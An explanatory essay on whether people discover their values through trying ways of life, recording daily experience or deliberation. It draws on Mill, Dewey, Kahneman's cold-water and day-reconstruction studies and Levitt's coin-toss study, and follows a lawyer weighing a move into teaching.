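# Finding out what you value by experience or by deliberation: how to choose, and how AI should help

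## What it is to discover a value, and three ways of trying

People are often unsure what matters to them, or how much. Philosophers and psychologists have developed several ways of finding out, some based on experience and others on deliberation. A person can learn from experience by trying a way of life and attending to the result, or by recording how ordinary days feel as they happen. When she deliberates, she weighs cases, principles, facts and arguments until she reaches a view. Experience and deliberation can lead to different answers, so she may also have to decide which to believe.

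Suppose a 35-year-old lawyer is wondering whether to become a schoolteacher. She earns well, her profession has some prestige, and she works most evenings. Teaching would pay less. It might be more useful, but marking might take up the evenings she now spends on contracts. She would say that money, status, usefulness and free evenings all matter to her, but she does not know how much each matters, so she cannot tell whether switching would be a good trade.

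Her position is common. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius points out in *What Do You Want Out of Life?* that most people can list what they care about in general terms but lack a sense of how much each item matters and what it would take to live up to it. Tiberius's example of the second, in the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, is that one person thinks valuing music means playing an instrument at a high level, while another thinks it means appreciating other people's performances. The lawyer's "usefulness" could likewise mean helping thirty children whose names she knows or winning a case that changes the law for people she will never meet. Discovering a value therefore usually means learning how much something already on the list matters and what it involves, rather than finding something wholly new.

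### What counts as a value

A value is something a person treats as important in deciding how to live, across many situations. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) lists the features of values that most researchers agree on. Values are beliefs about desirable goals, and they are tied to feelings, so someone who values independence becomes agitated when it is threatened. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. They also rank their values, and this ranking guides what they do, because almost any action serves some values and works against others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition and security but mean giving up some pleasure and novelty.

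Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, describes the same thing from the point of view of the person who values something. To value something is to have a coordinated pattern of emotion and motivation towards it, and to see it as relevant to how your life is going. A person who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys it, is disappointed when she misses a ballet recital, and considers how well she has done as a parent when she judges how her life is going.

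Preferences are less stable than values, and people rarely hold them to any standard. The lawyer may want the office with the better view and stop caring a week after she gets it. Nobody would ask her to justify wanting it, whereas people do expect reasons for a value. Economists often infer preferences from choices. Joe Edelman, who writes about designing institutions around values, objects that if we inferred values from choices alone, nobody could ever fail to live by their values. A person who meant to be honest with a friend and lost her nerve would have "revealed" a preference for dishonesty. Likewise, the lawyer may stay at her firm for another year because she has a mortgage or hasn't got round to deciding.

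Some evidence also suggests that everyday acts are a poor guide to a person's values. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) compared the values of 703 people in Poland with how often they did 209 ordinary things, from washing dishes to buying a book. Most of the correlations were weak. Religious practice went with tradition, and reading and studying went with independent thought, but few other links were even moderate. Some weak correlations were to be expected, because the researchers deliberately did not pick activities for their bearing on values, but activities like these make up most of daily life.

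Unlike a value, a goal can be reached. For example, the lawyer could achieve the goal "Qualify as a teacher by 37". The psychologist Kurt Lewin drew this distinction in 1951. As Steinert (2023) recounts in *Psychology and Value*, Lewin held that nobody ever arrives at fairness, but that it guides which concrete aims a person takes up. Usefulness would still guide the lawyer after she had qualified, and it could also lead her to conclude that the goal had been a mistake.

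Moods cause more trouble, because feeling is part of valuing and the two are easy to confuse. A mood affects how everything seems for a while and then passes. The lawyer's gloom on a Sunday evening may reflect something real about her work, or it may come from bad sleep, and she can't tell which from a single Sunday.

Social norms, finally, are other people's expectations of one's behaviour, usually in specific situations. Her parents and colleagues may expect someone with her training to stay in the law. She can comply without believing in the expectation. She may also have adopted it as her own, in which case it has become a value with the same content. A rough test is whether she would hold herself to it even if nobody would ever know she had broken it.

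But suppose she sincerely judges that usefulness matters, yet is bored whenever she does unpaid work for poor clients. A review of Tiberius's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the difficulty that when feelings and judgement conflict, it becomes unclear whether, or how much, the person values the thing. Much of the disagreement over the experiential and deliberative routes is about how to understand people in this state.

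### How values hang together

Schwartz's theory is the most widely used account of how one person's values relate to one another. It distinguishes ten basic values (nineteen in a later refinement) and arranges them in a circle according to the motives behind them. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, someone who seeks success by her society's standards, which Schwartz calls achievement, will often find that power and prestige serve the same end. Values on opposite sides conflict, since one act can rarely serve both. Pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, and pursuing novelty tends to undermine custom. The values form four broad groups. Self-enhancement (power, achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (care for people close to one, and for everyone else and nature). Openness to change (independence, stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security,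 conformity, tradition), while pleasure shares something with both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports support for the ten values from 64,271 respondents in 210 samples across 67 countries. People everywhere seem to share the pattern of conflicts but differ a great deal in which values they put first.

For the lawyer, money and status both belong to self-enhancement and being useful belongs to self-transcendence, so she faces one of the standard oppositions between values. Free evenings don't belong to any one category, because she might want them for pleasure, for independence, or for time with people she loves. Her reason would change what she should look for in a new job.

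### The long-run ordering and the priorities of the moment

A person's ranking of her values can stay steady for years while the weight she gives them changes from hour to hour. Skimina and colleagues call the steady part value traits and the momentary part value states. Someone who values kindness highly is more alert than others to occasions that call for it, though she does not always act kindly. The distinction also explains how people can care about opposed values, since they act on them at different times.

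*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) brings together earlier studies that gave the same people the same values questionnaire twice. Their answers correlated at about 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same standing relative to everyone else. The shortfall is probably partly noise in the questionnaires, but part of it is real change. Values adapt after large events such as emigration, and *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found from long-running German surveys that they keep developing in adult life, though more slowly than before adulthood. So at 35, the lawyer's ordering of values is fairly stable but still developing.

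People make actual decisions using their priorities of the moment. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes someone offered a better-paid job in another city, whose partner would rather stay. Both advancement and the relationship matter to this person. How much each matters at the time of choosing best predicts the choice, and that depends partly on what has just had the person's attention. The lawyer might lean towards the firm on the day a friend makes partner, and towards the classroom when a former trainee writes to thank her. A decision about the next twenty years ought to follow her long-run priorities, but she has to make it on a particular day. Each of the three methods is partly a way of dealing with this problem.

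### Three methods

| Method | What counts as evidence | Who judges | When the verdict comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a way of life | How living that way goes, side effects included | The person who has lived it | After the trial, often months or years in |
| Recording experience as it happens | On-the-spot reports of what one is doing and how it feels | The person at each moment, then whoever adds up the reports | In pieces; a pattern takes days or weeks |
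| Deliberating | Reasons, facts, judgements about cases, and how well they fit together | The person reflecting, at some distance from events | Before any commitment, and open to revision |

John Stuart Mill called trying a way of life an experiment in living. The lawyer would take a term's unpaid leave to teach or, if the firm refused, run a weekly class, which would involve no pay cut and little of the marking. Part of the appeal is that, as Edelman notes, people often discover only by trying to live by a value that it has side effects they had not foreseen or rests on a misconception.

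Recording would change only how she observes her life. The standard technique in psychology is experience sampling, in which a device prompts people during the day to report what they are doing and how it feels. In a second study, Skimina and colleagues used this technique to ask about values. They prompted 374 people seven times a day for a week, asking what they had been doing in the past fifteen minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. The lawyer could do this for a few weeks at the firm. She might learn that the client meetings she complains about are the best hours of her week, or that she spends her closely guarded evenings looking at a screen. She would learn nothing directly about classrooms, because the record would cover only her current life.

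To deliberate, she would first find out what teachers earn, how many hours they work, and whether a firm would take her back after three years. Then she would imagine cases that separate considerations her real options combine. Would she teach if it paid her present salary? If she says yes at once, money is much of the reason she stays in law. Would she stay in law if it paid a teacher's wage but kept its prestige? Would she still want to teach if her friends never heard about it and so could not admire her for it? She could do all this in a weekend, at no cost, and have an answer before resigning.

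### How the methods mix

Hardly anyone uses only one of these methods. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought they were phases of a single process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that, in his view, people start to deliberate when habit fails. They run a thought experiment about what to do, act on the result, and revise their judgement in light of what happens. The entry gives the example of someone who loves ice cream but keeps getting stomach aches. She notices the pattern, works out that lactose is the cause, imagines living with pills or with a substitute, tries the substitute, and finds she likes it just as much. Observation, reasoning and trial all contribute to that outcome.

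The lawyer's case mixes experience and deliberation in the same way, with more room for error. If she teaches for a term and ends it exhausted, the reason may be that teaching is like that for her, that being new at anything is tiring, or that the school was badly run. She has to interpret the term, perhaps by remembering how her first year at the firm felt, and interpreting is deliberation. Her weekend of imagined cases depends just as much on experience. When she pictures herself in front of a class, she draws on memories of her own teachers and of training junior colleagues, and she may remember those selectively. Even with a careful record, someone has to choose the questions and decide whether an hour of boredom cancels an hour of pride, which counting the hours can't settle.

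The disagreement is over which kind of evidence should take priority when different kinds conflict. Dewey thought that argument could make a value judgement a plausible hypothesis, but that only acting on it and seeing how one values the results could confirm it. Tiberius gives feeling at least as much weight as thought. She advises people to notice their reactions as they occur and to listen to friends, who may be the first to notice that someone who claims to love great literature falls asleep over classic novels. A defender of deliberation can reply that reactions can be criticised too, since people enjoy things they have good reason to think worthless.

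### Three questions to keep apart

The lawyer begins with a first-order question, "What do I value?" Her answer would be something like "usefulness more than status, but not more than a secure income".

She may then find that her methods disagree. Suppose weeks of records show that she is content at the firm, but her considered view is that the work is trivial. More records or another weekend of reflection will not help much, because each would probably give the same result as before. She needs a view about what contentment is evidence of, and about how far to trust her considered judgements. Which method to trust is the second-order question, and she could have firm opinions about it without knowing what she values.

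There may be no fact about how much income the lawyer would give up to be useful, so two equally careful searches could reach different answers. Her values would then be under-defined. Some philosophers go further and say that people partly make their values while looking for them. A tie between careers is different, because the lawyer could have definite values and still face two options that serve them equally. Tiberius argues that even a person with clear values has no single best life, only a set of lives that would fulfil those values about equally well. Early on, the set may include being a teacher, a doctor or a baker; after twenty years of legal practice it will have changed.

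Whether there is a fact about how much money matters to her affects what it means to trust a method. If there is, a good method tends to find it, and we can ask how often a method gets it wrong. If there isn't, she can't judge methods by their accuracy and would have to choose one on other grounds, such as whether she could live with the result and explain it to herself later.

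## The case for trying a way of life

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for this method in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people are fallible and that most of their beliefs are at best half true, so they need to hear opinions different from their own. He applied the same reasoning to conduct. Since nobody yet knows all the good ways to live, people should be free to try "different experiments of living", and "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically".

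The usual alternative to experimenting is to follow custom. The lawyer could do what other lawyers of her age do. Mill took custom seriously as evidence because it reflects what other people have learned from experience, and he thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before. But custom can mislead her. The experience behind it may be narrow, people may have misread it, or it may not suit her even if they read it correctly. Even if most lawyers who leave the profession regret it, she may not be like them. Mill compared a life to a coat, which fits only if it is made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from.

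Mill also thought that people develop preferences of their own only by making choices. He described people who ask only what is usual for someone in their position, until they have no inclination except for what is customary. If the lawyer has lived like that, consulting her preferences won't help her much, because she may not have formed any on this subject.

### Asking people who have lived both ways

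She could also learn from other people's trials. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed a way to decide which of two pleasures, or two ways of life, is better to have. It amounts to a procedure:

1. Choose the two ways of life to compare.
2. Find people who know both and are equally able to appreciate both.
3. Ask which they prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it.
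4. If all or almost all clearly prefer one, count it as the more desirable. If they would keep it even at the price of more discontent, and would not swap it for any amount of the other, count it as better in kind.
5. If they disagree, go with the majority.

Mill called people who have experienced both of two pleasures the only competent judges of which is better, and he allowed no appeal from their verdict. He pointed out that even for a simpler question, such as which of two pains is worse, we have to ask people who have felt both.

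The lawyer would need to talk to people who have both practised law and taught. She should look beyond the former lawyers she meets in staffrooms, since the ones who disliked teaching have probably left.

The difficult step is deciding who is competent to judge. Mill knew that many people are enthusiastic about noble things in youth but become lazy and selfish later. They seem to have known both lives and chosen the worse. He replied that they had already lost the capacity for the better one. He called this capacity "a very tender plant" and thought people lost it if their work and company gave them no chance to exercise it. This may well happen to some people. But if preferring the lower pleasure proves that someone can no longer appreciate the higher, no one's preference could ever count against Mill's ranking.

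To escape the circle, we would need some way to recognise good judges before hearing what they prefer. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, suggests that experience trains a person's perception, much as an oil painter learns to see the difference between two whites that look identical to everyone else. On this reading, the judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is better, because they perceive more, but it doesn't make the pleasure better. We could then identify a good judge of poetry by testing whether he notices more in a poem, without asking whether he prefers poetry to the pub. An equivalent test for a whole career is harder to imagine.

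Mill's procedure for judging pleasures does not depend on his own ranking of them. He put poetry and philosophy near the top, which many readers suspect only reflects the taste of an educated Victorian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* treats the quality of any given pleasure as an open question, to be settled by continuing experiment and comparison.

Majority rule is a bigger problem for someone in the lawyer's position. Suppose sixty of a hundred people who have done both jobs prefer teaching. That might settle which job suits more people, but she could easily be like the other forty. Mill's remark about coats counts against his own fifth step here. She would do better to ask how the sixty differ from the forty, and she may have to try teaching to find out which group she is in.

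### Mill's own life as a test

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that Mill had lived through an experiment of this kind himself. She starts from the idea that experience can test a conception of the good, meaning a view about what makes a life worth living. Such a view implies something about how life will go for someone who lives by it. If their life goes very differently, that counts against the view.

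Mill's upbringing provided the test. His father, James Mill, was an ally of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that only its amount matters. James Mill educated his son to lead the next generation of reformers. The boy began Greek at three and Latin at eight, and was soon editing Bentham's work and campaigning for his ideas. He expected that working for other people's happiness would make him happy.

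In the autumn of 1826, aged twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted happened at once, and realised he would not. "I seemed to have nothing left to live for," he wrote in his *Autobiography*. He found no remedy in Bentham's theory. He began to recover when he read the Romantic poets, above all Wordsworth, and he came to believe that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as reform their institutions.

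Anderson reads Mill's breakdown as evidence against Bentham's view, and his recovery as support for a different view, on which some goods are higher than others. Enjoying a poem is partly recognising that something in it is excellent. Anderson argues that Mill needed this kind of response, and that someone who thought of the good only as a quantity of pleasant sensation could not keep it up.

Anderson judges a conception of the good by whether it lets a person understand herself in a way she finds compelling and is "capable of explaining and resolving her predicament". Unhappiness alone does not refute it, since everyone has bad months. It fails if she has lived by it in earnest, reaches a crisis, and can use it neither to understand the crisis nor to get out of it. The case against it is stronger if a rival view lets her do both. Suppose the lawyer believes that income and status make a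 good life, has plenty of both, and is miserable. She can blame tiredness. But if she is just as miserable after a long holiday, and cheers up only in weeks when she has helped somebody, not being useful to others seems to explain her misery better than tiredness does.

The obvious objection is that one life has no control group, so we can't know how Mill would have fared if he had been raised on the same theory by a gentler father. Overwork might have caused his breakdown, and so might his father, whose children feared him. Mill himself said he was in "a dull state of nerves", of a kind everybody has occasionally. His low periods also returned throughout his life, long after he had changed his philosophy.

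A defender of Bentham can also accept the whole story and still hold that pleasure is the only good. On this reading, which Clark sets out, Mill stopped getting pleasure from politics and later got it from poetry and love. Clark rejects the reading because Mill experienced the change as a liberation, in which he discovered needs that his education had left unmet. Clark fairly reports how the change seemed to Mill, but the account comes from Mill's autobiography. Mill wrote it partly to assess his father's educational methods, and he may have shaped the story to fit that purpose.

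Anderson's criterion partly answers the objection that Mill's case has no control group. A doctor with a single patient has none either, so she compares explanations by how much of the case each accounts for. By that standard, Mill's crisis is good evidence against an education that trained his intellect and neglected his feelings, but weaker evidence about what is ultimately good. Mill still said that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, though he gave up Bentham's assumption that only the amount of pleasure matters.

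### Acting first and understanding later

Dewey thought that only action could confirm a value judgement, and he distinguished finding something satisfying from judging it satisfactory. Finding it satisfying is a fact about how one feels now. Judging it satisfactory means predicting that it will still serve once its conditions and consequences are known, and that prediction can turn out false. A good first lesson would be satisfying for the lawyer, but whether teaching is satisfactory depends on how she feels about it in February, with sixty essays to mark.

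Dewey also held that people cannot properly value an end apart from what it takes to reach it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he used Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners find that the meat is delicious, and people start burning down houses to get more. They do like the pork, but nobody who considered the loss of the house would value the meal so highly. Trying a way of life is useful partly because people also experience what it requires. When the lawyer imagines being useful as a teacher, she can leave out the marking, which she would have to do if she taught for a year.

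Herminia Ibarra, who studies careers and organisations, found that people who change careers tend to act before they know what they want, whereas the common advice is to work out what you want and then look for a job that matches. Her book *Working Identity* (2003) draws on interviews with about forty managers and professionals in mid-career. Most of them took on side projects or temporary work and got to know people in other fields, and they could say what they had been looking for only afterwards. The interviews are good evidence about how career changes happen. They are weaker evidence that acting first works better, because Ibarra chose people who were making or attempting a change, which left out anyone who had thought the matter through and contentedly stayed put.

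### A coin toss for major decisions

Ideally we would take many people who are undecided about a change, choose at random who makes it, and see how their lives go. The economist Steven Levitt came close with a website, launched in January 2013, where people who could not make up their minds could toss a virtual coin to decide (*Heads or Tails*, Levitt 2020). He recruited mainly through his *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, with help from Reddit and a few newspapers and magazines. The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Some questions were trivial, such as whether to grow a beard. The most common serious ones were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses) and whether to end a relationship (1,686).

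Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant making no change for at least that long. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later. About 30 per cent had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed.

At two months, 63 per cent of people had done what the coin said, compared with about half expected by chance if they had ignored it. For important decisions, such as those about jobs, relationships and children, the figure was 56 per cent, meaning that heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to go through with an important change.

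Those who made an important change were happier than those who did not, by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale at two months and 1.0 at six. But people who go through with a change may differ from people who don't in all sorts of ways. The coin allows a fairer comparison, because chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt took the difference in happiness between the two groups and divided it by the difference in how many of them had changed:

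effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, his results imply that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier at six months. Dividing by 0.11 gives an effect of roughly 2.2 points for the people whom the coin swayed. At two months the estimate was 0.6 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Smaller decisions made no clear difference to happiness at either time.

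The results fit the case for trying things. These people were undecided, so if they had judged their options well, leaving and staying should have worked out about equally well on average. Leaving worked out better, so they seem to have given too little weight to something they found out by making the change.

The study has several limitations, though. The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, many were Levitt's fans, and all were willing to consider letting a coin decide. The effect applies only to people whose decision the coin changed, and they may have been long overdue for a change. Many people also dropped out, and the study ended before some were due a second survey, so the six-month result for important decisions rests on 2,874 responses from about 8,000 tosses. The missing responses would bias the result most if happy people were more likely to respond after heads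 than after tails, but Levitt found no sign of this. Friends' ratings matched participants' own accounts of how much happier people who made a change were, but there were too few ratings to check the estimate based on the coin.

The figures for single decisions are very rough. Quitting a job had an estimated effect of 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, but the plausible range runs from under one point to nearly ten. The lawyer could conclude that quitting probably did not make the study's undecided participants miserable, but little more. In his article, Levitt calls the results "merely suggestive". That fits the evidence better than his advice in *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), the publisher's announcement, to choose change whenever you cannot decide.

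The study also measured happiness, which is not the same as learning what one values. Levitt came closest to measuring the latter when he asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision. Those whom the coin had pushed into an important change were much more likely to say yes, although they were not yet measurably happier. They may have learned something about what mattered to them that had not yet affected their happiness, or they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

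### Trials that cannot be undone, and who pays for them

Some of Levitt's participants were deciding whether to have a child, and 42 tosses were about adopting one. Nobody can try parenthood for a term and then go back. Mill's argument works best for changes that a person can reverse, and he said little about the others. People are usually advised to start with something smaller, such as looking after a friend's children for a week, but a trial that is easy to leave omits much of the real experience, including being unable to leave. The lawyer has a milder version of this problem. Her weekly class is safe because she keeps her salary, so it can't show her how she would feel about losing that income. A separate difficulty is that some experiences may change a person so much that she judges the result by new standards.

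Mill's main restriction was that people should experiment at their own "risk and peril" and without injuring others. Few major changes fully meet that condition. If the lawyer takes a large pay cut, her family also has less money, and her first pupils have a teacher who is partly testing whether she likes the job. Ending a relationship affects at least two people, yet Levitt surveyed friends and relatives only about the happiness of the person who tossed the coin. A trial can therefore look like a success because nobody measured how it harmed other people. Mill himself was also the subject of an experiment that his father chose for him.

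### Experiments by whole communities

In *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Schliesser (2024) observes that Anderson's account is strikingly "first-person-ish". The aim is self-understanding, and the person in the crisis has to find the explanation compelling. That makes sense if she is asking what she values. But outsiders have trouble checking her conclusion, and it may not apply to them.

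Other philosophers treat experiments in living as something groups do. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, argues that diverse populations discover new ways of living together through continuing trials, and that these trials test rules for dealing with one another as well as ideas of a good life. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, applies the idea to societies, using cases from the abolition of slavery. If a society changed its norms through a process of learning, such as experiments in living, we have some reason to think the new norms are better without assuming so from the start.

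Robert Owen tried something like this before Mill wrote. Owen, a successful manufacturer, ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark. He believed workers would be far more productive if they had decent housing and education, and that children should go to school before they went to work. The village made him a lot of money. In *A New View of Society* (1813–16), he called it an experiment and declared that it had shown his principles held for all people in all circumstances.

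New Lanark is decent evidence that a mill could treat its workers better and still make a profit, but poor evidence about what the workers valued. Owen published no data on his methods, as Schliesser notes, and he designed the village from above to produce orderly and disciplined people. He also had the children taught his principles from an early age, so their later agreement with those principles would prove little. Owen went on to back smaller communities organised from below, most famously New Harmony in Indiana, which was founded in 1825 and broke up within a few years. It is hard to say what that failure refuted, because a community can collapse when its members quarrel or run out of money, as well as when they have the wrong values.

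Still, some values are hard to test alone, because how well they work depends on whether other people live by them too. Suppose the lawyer stops answering emails after six. She may lose clients to colleagues who still answer, and decide that free evenings aren't worth the loss. If the whole office stopped for three months, she would be testing a different way of life and might reach the opposite conclusion.

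## The case for recording experience as it happens

Mill thought we can only find out which of two pains is worse by asking people who have felt both. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues did almost exactly that, and most people chose the option with more pain. This result matters to anyone who tries out a way of life, because she will usually judge it from memory.

### The cold-water experiment

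Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, put 32 male students through two trials each. In the short trial, a student held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree. For most students, the extra 30 seconds hurt less but were still unpleasant. The students used a dial to rate their discomfort continuously from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. By the end of the long trial, it had dropped by 2.7 points.

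The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69 per cent) picked the long one. Anyone trying to minimise pain would have picked the short one, because the long one contained all the same pain and some more. When the researchers ran the experiment again without the dial, 24 of 37 students picked the long trial.

According to Kahneman and his co-authors, this happens because people judge a past episode mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In an earlier study, participants saw ratings of another person's discomfort, taken every five minutes, and thought the series 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series adds five minutes of discomfort, so its total is higher (19 against 15), but the average of its worst and final ratings is lower (6 against 8). Colonoscopy patients showed the same pattern. Their procedures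 lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and the length made no significant difference to how bad they later said the procedure had been.

Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge. Kahneman and colleagues call their choice a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have asked for 30 more seconds in the water. That seems right for cold water, where nobody mentioned any advantage of the longer trial. Such a choice is less clearly a mistake in a career, since a person might reasonably care that a hard year ended well. The researchers also expected duration to count for more when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect, and a school term is far longer than a 90-second trial. Still, if the lawyer's term of teaching ends with a card signed by the whole class, she may remember the term as better than it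 was.

### Two ways of keeping a record

Experience sampling avoids most of this problem because people answer as the day goes on. They typically keep it up for a week or so, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013). In the study by Skimina and colleagues, the seven daily prompts came at random times between 9.30 am and 9.30 pm, at least an hour apart, and each set of questions expired after 45 minutes.

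Because the prompts come at random times, people can't choose which moments to report. Longer activities also tend to get more prompts, so if the lawyer is in a meeting for a quarter of her prompts, she probably spends about a quarter of her day in meetings. But the prompts only sample her experience. Seven prompts in twelve hours is roughly one every hour and three-quarters, so a week with five hours of meetings would produce about three reports on meetings. She would need several weeks of reports before she could say much about them.

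The other technique is the day reconstruction method, in which people go back over the previous day in detail. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*, set out the procedure:

1. The participant writes down when she woke up and went to sleep yesterday.
2. She divides the day into episodes, like scenes in a film. Most last between 15 minutes and two hours. She gives each one a name, a start and end time, and a few notes. Nobody else will read the notes, so she can include things she would not tell a researcher.
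3. She opens a second envelope, which contains questions about each episode: when it began and ended, what she was doing, where, and with whom.
4. She rates twelve feelings for each episode, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). They include being happy, warm, competent, worried, tired, and impatient for the episode to end.

The questions stay in a separate envelope because people who knew them in advance might pick out different episodes. The exercise takes 45 to 75 minutes. It covers the entire day and shows how long each episode lasted, but it again depends on memory, though only of one day. The same team tried it on 909 employed women, and their results, reported in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), closely matched earlier findings from experience sampling.

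### From ratings to an average

Ratings and durations together give a profile of a week, and the usual way to summarise it is an average in which each activity counts in proportion to the time it took:

average feeling = sum of (time × rating) ÷ total time

Suppose the lawyer records a trial week at a school and an ordinary week at the firm, rating how much she enjoyed each hour on a scale from 0 to 6.

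| Week | Activity | Hours | Rating | Hours × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | In class | 20 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Teaching | Marking | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Teaching | Meetings | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Law | Drafting | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Law | With clients | 10 | 3.5 | 35 |

Each week comes to 125 points over 40 hours, an average of 3.125, so the averages give her no reason to prefer either job.

Her memory might well have given her a preference. Suppose people judge whole working weeks by the best moment and the last. The cold-water study did not test this. A teaching week would then score 4.5 if it finished in the classroom and 2.75 if it finished in a staff meeting, while the law week would score 3.25 or 3.5. She would prefer teaching only if the teaching week finished in the classroom.

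The average also hides that half of her teaching hours are better than anything at the firm and the other half are worse. Adding up the points treats an hour at 4.5 and an hour at 1.5 as equal to two hours at 3, and she may not agree. She might find the low hours easy to put up with, or she might dread them all weekend. But she can still use the profile to decide what to look into. If another school gave her ten hours of marking instead of fifteen, and she spent the other five in class, her average would rise to about 3.4.

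### Pleasure and purpose

The lawyer's ratings cover enjoyment, but she also wants to be useful. None of the twelve feelings in the day reconstruction questionnaire is about whether an episode was worthwhile, though "competent/capable" probably comes closest. *Accounting for the richness of daily activities* (White and Dolan, 2009) therefore adapted the method to ask about thoughts as well as feelings, including how rewarding people found each activity.

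This changed the ranking considerably. Work and time with children ranked fairly low on pleasure alone, as time with children had in Kahneman's research. The Psychologist reported that work ranked highest on reward, with time with children not far behind. Commuting ranked low on both. White and Dolan suggested that parents who say they enjoy their children may be right after all, if "enjoy" covers reward as well as pleasure.

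Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) found a similar split in *Morality in everyday life*, for which they prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, people reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, how happy they were, and how clear a sense of purpose they had. About 29 per cent of the 13,240 reports included such an act. Happiness differed most between people who had been treated well and people who had been treated badly, while sense of purpose varied most with what people had done themselves. People reported the act and the feeling together, so the study can't show that doing good causes a sense of purpose. But it suggests that someone who records only happiness will learn more about how others treat her than about what she does for them.

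So the lawyer should probably rate purpose too. Suppose that for teaching she rates class time 5, marking 3.5 and meetings 1, and for law she rates drafting 2 and client work 4. Teaching then averages 3.9 for purpose and law 2.5, so teaching comes out ahead because the jobs tie on enjoyment.

This was easy only because law and teaching tied on enjoyment. If law had been half a point ahead, she would have had to decide how much purpose counts, because teaching would come out ahead only if purpose made up more than about 26 per cent of the combined score. She can't get that percentage from her records, however long she keeps them. It is close to what she originally wanted to know, which was how much being useful matters to her compared with other things.

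### Asking about values directly

She could try to avoid this problem by recording values instead of feelings. Participants in the study by Skimina and colleagues did this, scoring nine aims from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Many of the results make sense. When people watched television, the aim that most often stood out was enjoying themselves, and when they studied alone, it was being better than others at something.

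Other results show how much answers depend on how a question is worded. To measure how much people valued wealth and resources, the researchers asked how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself". People rated this highly when they were eating, sleeping and resting, presumably because food and rest are good for you. The aim most often linked to working was helping "someone you did not know". The researchers doubted that this usually motivates people at work. Answers to that question followed much the same pattern as answers about doing what someone else expected, so they concluded that participants had partly taken the two questions to mean the same thing. After a day of answering clients' emails, the lawyer could easily record that being useful had been very important to her, when she had mainly been doing what clients expect of a lawyer.

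*Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* compared how important the same participants considered values in the moment with how they ranked them in general, and the two orders differed substantially. The researchers suggest that what matters to people at a given moment depends more on the situation than on their general ranking. Another explanation is that people may flatter themselves when they rank their values in general, and the daily record is closer to the truth. The comparison can't settle which explanation is right, because the two orders would differ in either case.

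### Do records correct self-deception?

People who favour recording experience as it happens tend to distrust general questions about it. Someone asked in general terms whether she likes her work consults her beliefs about herself, which may be years out of date. *SEMA3*, an article introducing software for surveys of daily experience, distinguishes general questions, which tap fairly stable beliefs, from questions about the present moment, which tap current experience. Norbert Schwarz, who helped to design day reconstruction, applied this distinction to parents in *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004). People feel they ought to say that they love spending time with their children, and he argued that asking about particular episodes avoids this problem.

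Records can also show patterns that nobody would notice in a single moment. Hofmann and colleagues found that people who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than average to do something bad later on, which few people would say of themselves.

But people can also misreport their behaviour on the spot. According to a news report on Hofmann's study, *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), participants were about three times as likely to report doing something moral as something immoral. They may have behaved that well, or they may have overlooked some of their worse behaviour or chosen not to report it.

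Critics' more basic objection is that feeling good is not the same as valuing something. A mother who sits up all night with a sick child would rate most of those hours very low. She is worried because she values the child, so the low rating is, if anything, evidence that she does. A happiness score also leaves out a person's judgement about how their life is going, which Tiberius counts as part of valuing. The lawyer's 1 for staff meetings could mean that she doesn't care about the school, or equally that she cares about it and thinks it is badly run.

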